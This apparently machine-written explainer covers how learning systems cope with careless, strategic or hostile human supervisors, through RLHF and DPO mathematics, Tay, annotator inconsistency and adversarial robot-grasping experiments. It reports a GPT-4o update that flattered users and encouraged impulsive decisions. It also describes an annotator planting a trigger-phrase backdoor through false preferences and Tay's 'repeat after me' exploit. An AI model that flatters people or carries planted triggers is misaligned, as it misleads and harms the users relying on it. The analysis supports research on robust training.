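# Learning from human supervisors who are careless, strategic or hostile

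## How machines learn from people, and what an uncooperative supervisor can do

Many machine-learning systems get their goals from people. A person might steer a robot arm through a task, mark a chatbot's reply as good or bad, or pick the better of two video clips. An algorithm then adjusts the system to do more of what that person seemed to want. "Supervisor" here covers anyone a paper might call a labeller, annotator, expert, trainer or user. Almost all of these methods depend on the supervisor wanting the system to do well. A smaller body of research in robotics, learning theory, game theory and language-model security deals with supervisors who don't.

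Suppose a robot arm is learning to pick up mugs. A camera records its attempts, and every few minutes a technician watches two short clips and is supposed to click on the better one. She expects the robot to replace her, so she clicks on the clip in which the mug falls. The arm's software has no other information about what a good attempt looks like, so after a few hundred clicks it may have learned to drop mugs.

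### What a supervisor can give

In a demonstration, the supervisor does the task or moves the robot's limbs through it. The learner can copy the movements, or it can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function (a rule that scores every behaviour) under which those movements would have been the best choice. Demonstrations are no use when people can't do the task themselves, for instance with a robot that has many joints and a nonhuman body.

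Giving approval or disapproval requires less of the supervisor. In TAMER, an early system, people scored an agent's actions as it went along, and the system used these scores to train a model of what they liked (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies collect the same kind of signal.

In a preference comparison, a person says only which of two behaviours is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and each answer took three to five seconds. Between half an hour and five hours of human time was enough to teach an agent Atari games and simulated robot movement, with feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. Needing so little feedback makes comparisons practical, but it also means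 that each answer shapes a great deal of behaviour that nobody looks at.

People can also intervene physically, by pushing the robot, taking over its controls or switching it off. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that robots usually treated a push as a disturbance. They responded safely, then resumed what they had been doing once the person let go. The paper instead treated the push as evidence that the robot had the wrong objective. Current robots rely heavily on such corrections, because free exploration on real hardware costs too much. The method in *BEE* (2026) holds the robot close to the human's corrections only along the dimensions of movement where the corrections are consistent. It averaged a 91.2% success rate over four manipulation tasks, against 57.5% for the better of two rival methods. Humanoid robots are harder to take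 over, and in *ROVE* (2026) the human interventions were often hesitant, inefficient or wrong, even though the people were trying to help, as they were in the other studies. A learner that treats every intervention as expert absorbs these faults.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies the feedback in them along nine dimensions. Comparisons are a small part of that range, but they have become the standard case through their use in training language models, and their mathematics is easy to follow.

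### Turning answers into a reward

Most systems that learn from comparisons use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every behaviour has a hidden score r, and the chance that a supervisor prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a firm grasp has a score of 2 and a clumsy one a score of 1. The formula gives a 73% chance that the supervisor picks the firm grasp. If the difference were 3 instead of 1, the chance would be 95%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference.

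Learning applies the formula in reverse, estimating the difference from the answers. If 73 of 100 answers favour the firm grasp, the difference that makes those answers most probable is the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. If the technician reverses every answer, only 27 favour the firm grasp and the fitted difference is about −1, so the learner ranks the two grasps in the wrong order with the same confidence. If she is bored and tosses a coin for half of her answers, about 62 still favour the firm grasp and the fitted difference shrinks to about 0.5, which is too small but has the right sign.

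Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, builds on this fit. Engineers start from a model that can already follow instructions and collect comparisons between its outputs. They use the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model, a network that scores outputs, to those comparisons. They then train the policy, the learner's rule for choosing what to do, to score well on the reward model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is meant to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is accurate. It also limits how much a falsified reward model can change the policy. RLHF made ChatGPT possible, but it is now one stage of several, as Lambert explains, and a growing share of training uses problems whose answers a program can check, which gives a hostile labeller no influence over that part. RLHF is still used for qualities that no program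 can check, such as tone and helpfulness.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the supervisor's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a policy already implies a score for each reply, proportional to the logarithm of how much more probable the reply has become than it was under the starting model. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. Each update makes the preferred reply more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the more the current scores disagree with the supervisor's answer, the stronger the update. This focuses training on the model's mistakes when the supervisor is honest, but it also gives false answers more weight when the model is already right. If the implied scores favour the better reply by 3, an honest answer has a weight of about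 0.05 and a reversed answer about 0.95, so it takes roughly twenty honest answers to offset one reversed answer. The same weights apply when fitting a separate reward model, because the loss has the same form.

### Where cooperation enters

These methods all allow for human mistakes, but treat them as noise around an honest answer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual model of data collection as a function of a human whose desires fit some reward function, the example shown, and random noise, then lists ways in which this model is wrong. To allow for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were uniformly random, reasoning that people slip at a constant rate even when the better clip is obvious. The learner's model therefore gives every answer a probability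 of at least 5%, which also limits the effect of a single deliberate lie but doesn't protect against a supervisor who lies every time.

The same assumption applies to much more than comparisons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off all fit one formula, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to e^(β × reward). The parameter β measures how rational the person is. At zero the choices are random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always picking the best option. Someone who switches the robot off could have left it running, so the robot should conclude that whatever it was about to do had a low reward. That inference is reasonable if a worried owner pressed the switch, but not if a prankster did. A supervisor who favours the worst options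 would need a negative β, which the paper's justification for the formula doesn't cover, because it assumes a person who settles for something close to the best.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the problem as a cooperative game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. In one example, the two make office supplies, with a paperclip worth θ and a staple worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, and a robot that took this as a plain preference for paperclips would make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04 on her own turn, but the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each,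 worth 50. The shared reward therefore gives her a reason to teach the robot without being told to.

If the person and the robot no longer share a reward, she can use her first move to mislead it. Suppose each paperclip is worth 0.9 and each staple 0.1, and she wants the robot to earn as little as possible. She makes two staples, and the robot responds by making 90 staples. It earns 9, when it could have earned 81 by making 90 paperclips.

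Christiano and colleagues describe their method as an instance of the cooperative game in which the person can act only by stating preferences. In *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) observed that both players in the cooperative game are "on the same team". They analyzed the opposite extreme, where one player's gain is the other's loss and only one of them knows the payoffs. Their informed player is a network intruder who may act to disguise his goal.

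### Careless, strategic and hostile supervisors

Uncooperative supervisors can be careless, strategic or hostile, and each kind calls for a different remedy. A careless supervisor answers partly or wholly at random, with no aim behind the errors. Casper and colleagues attribute this to boredom, time pressure and pay per example, which rewards cutting corners, and they note that some workers now hand the job to a chatbot. A strategic supervisor isn't trying to break the system, but she misreports her preferences when that moves the result her way. Suppose three people say how long a chatbot's answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the designer takes the average. Their true wishes are 2, 4 and 6, so honest answers give 4. If the third person says 10 instead, the average becomes 5.3, which is closer to the 6 she wanted. A hostile supervisor wants the learner to fail, or to pick up some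 behaviour that its designers don't want.

An annotator's answer can only be false relative to some standard, and it isn't always clear what that standard is. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case an answer is wrong if the designers would have answered differently. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to settle the matter, as a representative sample of the public. In this last role, a sincere minority opinion isn't an error, but a random click or a tactical exaggeration still misrepresents what the person thinks. A filter that removes people who disagree with the majority can therefore make sense for a question of fact but be quite wrong for a question of taste.

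How much harm a supervisor can do depends on how many answers she controls and which ones. In the Atari experiments the learner chose the pairs to be compared, favouring those on which its own predictions varied most, so a dishonest supervisor could not pick which pairs she judged. Some early chatbot projects, however, let annotators hold open-ended conversations with the model. Casper and colleagues point out that an annotator with that freedom could plant a hidden behaviour with a few lies, by preferring harmful replies whenever a certain trigger phrase appears and answering honestly otherwise.

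A supervisor who can watch the learner change can also save her false answers for when they will have the most effect. The contractors who compared clips saw the agent's recent behaviour but needed no understanding of the algorithm. An attacker with access to the reward model would know far more. A single odd answer proves nothing, but if each answer comes with a name or a stable account number, the designer can judge a supervisor by her whole record. The designer may not get these identifiers, though. Lambert reports that laboratories often buy comparisons in weekly batches from outside vendors, which puts a company between the designer and the people making the comparisons.

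### Falsifying the measure, or making the task harder

The technician in the mug example could instead leave the clips alone and knock the mug out of the robot's gripper, while a sensor records whether the mug stayed up. Her motive would be the same, but the robot would learn something different. Every dropped mug would be recorded as dropped, so the learner would still know which attempts worked, and the grasps that withstood her would probably be the better ones. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019), who named the assumption of "a cooperating human supervisor" in *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, had people do much the same to a simulated arm.

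False clicks corrupt the learner's measure of success. More training makes the arm better at the wrong thing while its internal scores rise. The designer can detect this only with another source of truth, such as honest supervisors or questions with known answers. Evidence that learners cope with one kind of opponent is therefore little evidence that they cope with the other. Papers call both kinds "adversarial", which makes them easy to confuse. Making the task harder can also prevent learning. If the technician knocks away every mug, the robot never sees a success.

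The same action can make a robot's task harder or give it false feedback, depending on how the robot interprets it. A hostile shove makes the task harder for a robot that treats pushes as disturbances. A robot like that of Losey and colleagues treats a push as information about its objective, so the same shove gives it false feedback. Similarly, a chatbot user who asks vicious questions but grades the replies honestly is making the task harder, while one who asks easy questions and praises the worst reply is giving false feedback.

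For each kind of supervisor, then, the evidence must show how badly learning fails and how much worse it gets as the share of false answers rises. It must also show what anyone can guarantee in advance. Such guarantees always require some limit on the supervisor, such as a corruption budget, which is the largest number of false answers a theorem allows for. Finally, it must show what a designer can detect without already knowing the truth, either from a single answer or from everything one person has said.

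## How often people answer carelessly or sabotage: records from deployed systems

Companies and researchers have counted how often people attack robots and how often paid raters contradict themselves. Very little of what they counted is false feedback to a learner, and they calculate rates over different units, from delivery trips to pairs of ratings. Two chatbot failures are famous, but there are hardly any public counts of the behaviour behind them.

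### Robots in public places

In a study presented in 2015, Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues sent a remotely operated robot through a shopping complex in Osaka. It asked anyone in its way to step aside, and went the other way if they didn't. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, children in groups with no adult nearby blocked it on purpose, insulted it (one called it an idiot eight times) and sometimes hit or kicked it. Nomura, Uratani and colleagues then interviewed children who had seriously abused the robot, and obtained 23 usable interviews with children aged five to nine. Of these children, 74% described the robot as human-like, and about half thought their behavior was stressful or painful for it. Everyone interviewed had already abused the robot, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how many of the children who passed it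 did so.

These children weren't trying to spoil anything the robot was learning, either. *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024) briefly reviews the research and reports that the reasons children most often give are curiosity, enjoyment and peer pressure. The Osaka team used its observations of abuse to build a model that predicted when abuse was likely, based on the length of an encounter, pedestrian density and whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. When the risk rose, the robot headed for a crowd or a tall person. This reduced abuse in the real mall, though the robot had to interrupt its work to escape. The children couldn't corrupt the model because the researchers recorded their kicks as abuse.

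Adults mistreat robots too. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a small humanoid robot offered gifts to people who didn't know they were in a study. Several young adults stole from it or touched it aggressively, and its requests to stop had mixed results.

Delivery robots have far more encounters with people. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes a crowd pounding one in Los Angeles, a man in Miami trying to throw one off a bridge, and three men in Sacramento who filmed themselves slamming one onto the pavement. Their video drew nearly 2.5 million views. Stories like these don't show how often abuse happens, because they don't give the total number of encounters, and duller encounters get less coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly is suddenly teeming with robots. Is resistance futile?* describes plenty of abuse, but also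 residents who help robots that get stuck. When a group of schoolchildren surrounded one robot, a passer-by shooed them away.

Some delivery robot companies have reported how often people interfere with their robots as a share of trips. Ali Kashani, chief executive of Serve Robotics, told Semafor in *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026) that mischief arose on less than 1% of 100,000 trips. He has also said that 11 of 10,000 deliveries were not completed. That count includes falls and infrastructure problems as well as human interference, so people rarely stop a delivery altogether. Briefly's *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism* reports a higher rate for Kiwibot, with vandalism in about 1,600 of its first 80,000 campus deliveries, or 2%. The companies may not have counted the same things, and operators have an obvious interest in reporting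 low numbers.

The 2% is a share of trips, so the share of hostile people must be much smaller. If a robot passes 200 people on each trip, and one person attacks it on one trip in fifty, then one passer-by in 10,000 is an attacker. Labelling work is different because each person supplies many answers. If a hundred labellers share the work equally and one of them is hostile, that person supplies 1% of the answers.

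Most of these attacks probably never reach a learning algorithm as feedback, since a kick isn't a response to a request for feedback. The companies do want data from the street, and Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) calls university campuses a "chaotic, real-world proving ground for physical AI". But if a recording of an attack ends up in a training set with the trip marked as a failure, that label is accurate. A kick could mislead only a robot that learns its objective from contact, like the one in Losey and colleagues' work, and none of the reports on delivery robots describes such a machine.

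### Tay, and an update that flattered its users

People who talk to a chatbot can influence its training much more directly. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter and some messaging services. Microsoft advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within hours Tay was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 90,000 tweets. In its apology, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, which it didn't describe. Microsoft had tested Tay against abuse before the release and already ran a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users.

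We know much less about how Tay learned than about what its users did. Many of them discovered that if they wrote "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever followed, which requires no learning. But Tay also posted some offensive messages in reply to ordinary questions. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay brought up Hitler. It might have picked this up from hostile users, or from the public data Microsoft used to build it. Microsoft never published enough to show which, or a count of how many users took part, whereas Meta later released conversations and ratings from its public chatbot BlenderBot 3. Tay is therefore good evidence that people will organise within hours to corrupt a public chatbot, but poor evidence of how a learner responds to them, although people often cite it for that.

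In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. As far as anyone knows, those ratings were sincere. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable reply. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

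In an invented example, the main reward gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while a score learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives the candid reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. Training on the main reward alone favours the candid reply. Adding the two scores gives the candid reply 1.4 and the flattering one 1.6, so training on the sum favours flattery.

This failure can happen even when no user is careless, strategic or hostile. The users reported what they liked at that moment, while OpenAI wanted replies that served them well, so a filter for dishonest feedback would have found nothing to remove. The company's usual checks also missed the problem. Its offline tests looked good, and the users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its launch process,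 and it released the update anyway.

### Paid annotators who contradict themselves

Paid annotation leaves better records, because the same person sometimes rates nearly the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such repeats in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a program to measure how similar the texts were in meaning, and they counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if one annotator's scores for them differed by 15 points or more.

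By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Neither rate is very reliable. A robustness check in the same paper covered 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold and found 54.9% inconsistent, so the rate depends heavily on how the pairs are chosen. The PluriHarms comparisons all come from seven pairs of requests. In four of those, one request was worse than the other, so a careful annotator should have scored them differently. The other three pairs are a cleaner test because each made the same request in different words, and their scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to another wording of it.

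Bad faith is probably not the main reason for such answers. The researchers read through 44 cases in PRISM where someone had scored an identical reply from the same model at least 15 points apart. In 25 of these, they judged that the annotator had no opinion to report. One annotator, for example, rated a chatbot's answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In 14 cases the annotator seemed to have formed a judgement on the spot. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. Only four cases looked like confusion or inattention, such as a 47 for a reply that merely repeated the user's words. The last case looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These are the researchers' interpretations, and a bored annotator would also score "Hello" at random. A reward model can't distinguish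 scores given without an opinion from careless ones either, and both are equally uninformative for training it.

To compare whole annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure, the inconsistency ratio. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and kept the cases where an annotator had rated at least five requests on a theme. The ratio is

variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the same annotator's scores

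If an annotator's scores on privacy have a variance of 400 and random sets of their scores have an average variance of 800, the ratio is 0.5, which suggests a fairly settled view of privacy. A ratio near 1 means that scores on the theme vary about as much as scores picked at random. The ratio is a debatable test of reliability, because a theme can contain both mild and severe requests, and an annotator who carefully tells them apart gets a higher ratio than one who marks them all as very harmful.

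The paper's main result is that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. The shift, 13.19 points, is the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. If both halves supplied equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points. For the labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, using only the more consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Those add up to 28, or 18.7% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, so the reported 18.6% may include labels that flipped when the more consistent annotators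 were removed. Some flips are expected in both comparisons because PluriHarms deliberately includes requests on which people disagree.

The direction of the gap matters more than its exact size. In the earlier grasp example, coin-tossing shrank the fitted difference but did not change its sign. If the less consistent annotators are also more lenient, their errors won't cancel out as the dataset grows, and a reward model trained on it will learn some of that leniency. Part of the pattern may come from the ratio, though, because people who rate a whole theme as very harmful look both strict and consistent.

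The PluriHarms data suggest that a company would struggle to find the bad annotators and dismiss them. Ratios varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad annotators, and most people were more consistent than chance. Age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost nothing. The contradictions also persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

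### Intent, hidden sabotage and the trained model

Damage to a robot doesn't show why someone attacked it. *Robot Vandalism* (2026) examines the burning of Waymo's driverless cars in Los Angeles in 2025, the vandalism of a Knightscope security robot in San Francisco in 2017 and the destruction of hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, in Philadelphia in 2015. It argues that some such attacks are political rather than senseless. The men in the Sacramento video captioned it "Protecting the world from AI", which may have been sincere or a joke. The consequences of vandalism can also be disputed. Retail Systems' *Starship Technologies ‘pulls delivery robots’ from Sheffield after 5 months* links the end of a British trial to a spate of vandalism, but Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *«Убирайтесь с нашей улицы»* that the company maintains the trial ended on schedule.

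Many attacks never enter official records. Philadelphia's police were not investigating two recent cases of delivery-robot abuse when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked about them, and Serve doesn't call the police or try to identify an attacker unless the situation is dangerous. Sabotage through feedback is even harder to notice because nothing breaks. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators 5–8% of their items twice, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 job. This would expose someone who clicks at random, but not someone who reverses every answer, because she would contradict herself no more often than an honest annotator.

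The effect on the trained model is mostly unknown. Ghafouri and colleagues changed the labels but didn't train a reward model on them, and they leave open whether filtering would produce a better one. OpenAI's finished model did become more flattering, but the update combined the thumbs data with several other changes, including fresher data and the use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, so the company couldn't say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. To separate such causes, researchers would need to plant a known share of false feedback and train the same model with and without it.

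## Robots trained by people who try to make them fail

Duan and colleagues included hostile people in a robot's training and measured the effect. These people tried to pull objects out of a simulated robot's gripper, and the robot learned from each attempt, but they never gave it a false answer. Stefanos Nikolaidis, one of the researchers, told USC Viterbi, the engineering school where he works, that people "won't always be collaborators with robots in the wild", and gave the violent children in the Japanese shopping complex as an example. His team wanted to know whether a robot could benefit from such treatment.

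### The snatching game

The two players take turns. The robot, a simulated Baxter arm, chooses where and at what angle to grip an object, and tries to pick it up. If it succeeds, the person presses a key to pull the object in one of six directions, always with the same force. The robot then receives a reward:

r = R_robot − α × R_human

R_robot is 1 if the robot picked the object up and 0 if it didn't. R_human is 1 if the person's pull dislodged the object and 0 otherwise, and α sets how much a successful pull reduces the reward. The reward is therefore 0 for a missed grasp, 1 for a grasp that survives the pull, and 1 − α for a grasp that doesn't.

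Training starts from a network that has already learned to grasp with nobody interfering. In each round, the network rates the possible grasps, the robot carries one out, and the person pulls on the object. The simulator checks whether the object is still in the gripper, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network according to the reward. The robot does not try to infer the person's goal, and a pull affects training only through what it does to the object.

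Suppose a grasp picks the object up with probability p, and the person then pulls it free with probability q. The average reward is p(1 − αq). Suppose also that gripping a bottle at the top works 90% of the time, but the person pulls the bottle free from 70% of those grasps. Gripping it in the middle works 80% of the time, and the person pulls it free from 10% of those grasps. A robot practising alone rates these grasps at 0.90 and 0.80, so it prefers the top. With α at 0.5, the ratings become 0.585 and 0.76, so it prefers the middle. In this example, any α above about 0.18 changes its choice.

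### Results with 25 participants

Twenty-five people took part, five for each of five objects, and each played for about ten minutes. Nobody told them that the robot was learning. The researchers then tested the policies under random disturbance and counted how often the robot kept hold of the object. For comparison, they trained some policies against a simulated adversary and others with no adversary.

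Averaged over the five objects, the robots kept their grip in about 47% of tests after training against people, 47% after training against the simulated adversary, and 26% after practising alone. As the researchers had predicted, training against people worked better than practising alone. They had also predicted that it would work better than training against a simulated adversary, but it did not.

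USC Viterbi's publicity, however, reported a success rate of 52% with a human adversary, 28% with a simulated one and 26.5% with a "human collaborator", and concluded that robots learn best from human adversaries. The experiment had no human collaborator, and the averages show no advantage for people over the simulation. Nikolaidis explained the supposed advantage by saying that humans understand stability better than learned adversaries do, which may be true.

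The benefit also varied by object, and on some objects training against a person didn't help at all. Based on the formula, one possible reason is that an adversary changes the robot's preferences only if some grasps resist pulling much better than others. If all the workable grasps on an object are about equally firm, or if the robot already prefers the firmest, the pulls only lower all the ratings.

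One participant began to help the robot instead of opposing it. If a helper pulls the object in harmless directions or further into the gripper, the robot gets a reward of 1 for every grasp that worked at first. It would get the same reward alone, so weak grips are still rewarded as much as firm ones. With five people per object, one helper can noticeably lower the average for that object.

In a separate run, one of the authors played the adversary for 200 episodes. The resulting policy succeeded 34% of the time, against 22% for the comparison policy. This is consistent with the main result, but it is a single run, and the adversary knew what result the researchers hoped for.

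### The robot adversary that came first

One of Duan's co-authors, Lerrel Pinto, had already tried the idea with a machine as the opponent. In *Supervision via Competition*, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016) tried to fix a weakness in how robots graded their own grasps. A force sensor in the gripper registers a success whenever the fingers close on something, even if the object is about to slip out. They added a second neural network that learned to break the grasp. In one version, this network shook the arm that held the object, choosing among 15 combinations of posture and direction. In the other, it used the robot's second arm to snatch the object, choosing among 36 grips.

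A missed grasp still scored 0. A successful one scored 1 minus α times the adversary network's estimate of its best chance of breaking the grasp. Duan and colleagues used the outcome of the actual pull. This rule uses a prediction instead, so a weak grasp that happened to survive would still lose points.

The researchers tested the robot on ten unfamiliar objects, with ten tries each. With a weak grip, it lifted the object in 47% of tries after ordinary training, 58% after training against the shaker and 65% after further training against the snatcher. With a full-strength grip and a rubber surface on the fingers, the figures were 68%, 80% and 82%. The robot trained without an adversary had learned from more grasps (56,000 compared with about 51,000), so a lack of data can't explain why it did worse. During these tests, the robot only had to lift the object 30 centimetres, with no adversary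 interfering. Duan and colleagues tested for resistance to disturbance, but here training against an adversary improved ordinary grasping too.

The test was small, at a hundred tries, and results varied widely between objects. With the full grip, successes rose from 3 to 8 out of 10 on one of two water guns and from 2 to 6 on a plush toy, but fell from 10 to 6 on a hand tool. The two-point gain from the snatcher came entirely from a toy turtle. The gripper could apply 35 newtons, but the researchers reduced this to 7 during adversarial training so that the adversary would win more often. If the adversary never won, every grasp would earn the same reward as in training without one.

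### Why the attacks helped

Duan's participants wanted the robot to fail, and it improved, but the game restricted what their hostility could do.

Most importantly, the participants had no control over the score. Like the technician who knocks the mug away, they made the task harder without changing how the robot's success was measured. Suppose instead that a participant had to report whether the robot still held the bottle at the end of each round, and reversed every report. The robot actually keeps hold in 27% of rounds when it grips the top and 72% when it grips the middle. Her reports would give 73% for the top and 28% for the middle. A grasp that missed the bottle every time would get a perfect score, so a robot trained on these reports would learn to miss.

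The fixed force mattered nearly as much. If the person could always pull the object free, q would be 1 for every grasp and the average reward would be p(1 − α). With α at 0.5, the top grip would earn 0.45 and the middle 0.40, so the robot would again prefer the top grip, as it did when practising alone. With α at 1, every grasp would earn zero and the robot would have nothing to learn from. Nikolaidis made the same point about a person who breaks the gripper, saying the robot "will continuously fail and never learn".

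With unlimited force, she could also deceive the robot even though the simulator measured every outcome correctly. She could leave the bottle alone whenever the robot gripped the top and wrench it away whenever it gripped the middle. The rewards would then be 0.90 and 0.40, and the robot would learn to avoid its better grip. With limited force she can't do this, because a firm grip withstands most of her pulls. The worst she can do is hold back against the weak grips, which gives 0.90 and 0.76 and leaves the robot preferring the top, as it did before. Duan's participants had no reason to try even that, since they didn't know the robot was learning. They just tried to win each round, which is also what Pinto's adversary network was trained to do. Neither experiment tested a person who plans ahead to spoil what the robot learns.

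Work on artificial adversaries confirms that their strength has to be limited. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of a robot on a narrow bridge. A strong disturbance may be harmless on open ground but can make the bridge impossible to cross, however long the robot trains. Their method therefore adjusts the attack to the situation, so that the robot can always achieve at least the worst-case return plus a set fraction of the difference between that and the undisturbed return. If an action is worth 10 undisturbed and 2 under the worst attack, a fraction of 0.3 means that the attack must leave a return of at least 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4 achievable.

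In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) limited the adversary through its incentives, by having it maximise the cost it causes divided by the square of the force it uses. Doubling the force therefore helps the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. On a simulated double pendulum, the controller trained this way had the lowest cost of the methods compared at every force level, including one stronger than any in training. The advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum. A designer can't change a human opponent's incentives this way, and has to restrict what the person can do, as the fixed force did.

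The robot also needs some competence before an opponent can help it learn. In Duan's game the person gets a turn only after a successful grasp, so a robot that nearly always missed would learn almost nothing from her in the ten minutes. Even though Pinto and colleagues had initialised their network with 40,000 earlier attempts, only 2,400 of about 9,000 attempts in the shaking experiment succeeded, and the adversary broke 500 grasps.

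The problem is worse for robots that can fall over. *RoboStriker* (2026), a system for humanoid boxing, addresses what it calls a "cold-start problem", in which robots can't develop tactics against an opponent until they can keep their balance. In a later version, the robots go through a warm-up phase based on recorded motion before they compete. During the development of *LiRA* (2024), a method that trains a walking robot with an adversary, an excessive disturbance tipped a real robot over and damaged its frame. The finished method limited disturbances to ordinary noise for the first half of training and strengthened them later.

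### Human disturbance in current robot training

In most recent projects, a person still disturbs the robot's work but is no longer trying to make it fail. For *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025), Huang, Liao and colleagues had two people record demonstrations. One steered the robot by remote control to pick up a piece of fruit and put it on a plate. The other moved the fruit when the gripper came within 15 centimetres, shifted the plate, or changed the instruction after the robot had grasped something. The first person then had to recover, and the robot learned by imitating those recoveries.

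The researchers fine-tuned the same pretrained model on either 80 disturbed demonstrations or 120 ordinary ones. The two sets contained about the same number of video frames. The model averaged 89% success with the disturbed data and 24% with the ordinary data, over tests with and without disturbance. It reached 65% with only a fifth of the disturbed data.

The disturbances may not fully explain this result. The disturbed demonstrations also covered more positions and table heights, while the ordinary ones kept the objects near the centre of the table. The model trained on ordinary data failed every test in which the fruit lay elsewhere, even when nobody moved it. A fairer comparison would use ordinary demonstrations with equally varied positions. The method also needs two workers at once, although the second needs less skill and intervenes only occasionally.

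The second worker is called an "adversarial operator" but is a cooperative colleague. The robot imitates the first worker, and it doesn't copy the second or use any scores from them. A hostile first worker could therefore use the remote control to teach it bad movements directly, and nothing in the method would prevent that.

Recordings of recovery seem to help only when there are enough of them. *RePO-VLA* (2026) trained two-armed robots on tasks such as folding towels and pouring liquid, with 200 expert demonstrations and 50 recoveries for each task. In the harder tests, a person interfered once per trial, for instance by moving an object or making it slip. With 50 recoveries, the full method didn't consistently beat its simpler first stage. With four times as many recoveries, it beat the model it had started from on two of the tasks, by an average of 45 points without interference and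 55 points with it.

Several of these systems were trained without hostile people. *HyperSim* (2026) added simulated adversarial trajectories to a robot's training data, then tested the robot by having a person abruptly move the target object while it worked. Success on this test rose from 25% to 60%. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a four-legged robot played an attack-and-defence game against people whose strategies it had not encountered in training. It performed better than the rival policies, two of which stayed safe in only 30% to 60% of trials when attacking. These results are consistent with the failure of Duan's second prediction. A robot can apparently learn to handle human interference without human adversaries, at least when the designer can simulate the kind of interference it will face.

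A robot shouldn't always stay on task when a person gets in the way, however. *Tripwire* (2026) introduced RoboHD, a set of 168 simulated kitchen scenes in which a person interferes with the robot's work. An episode counts as a success only if the robot finishes without touching the person. Snatching games have no such rule, and a robot trained only to keep its grip might learn to hold on to something that a person has good reason to take away.

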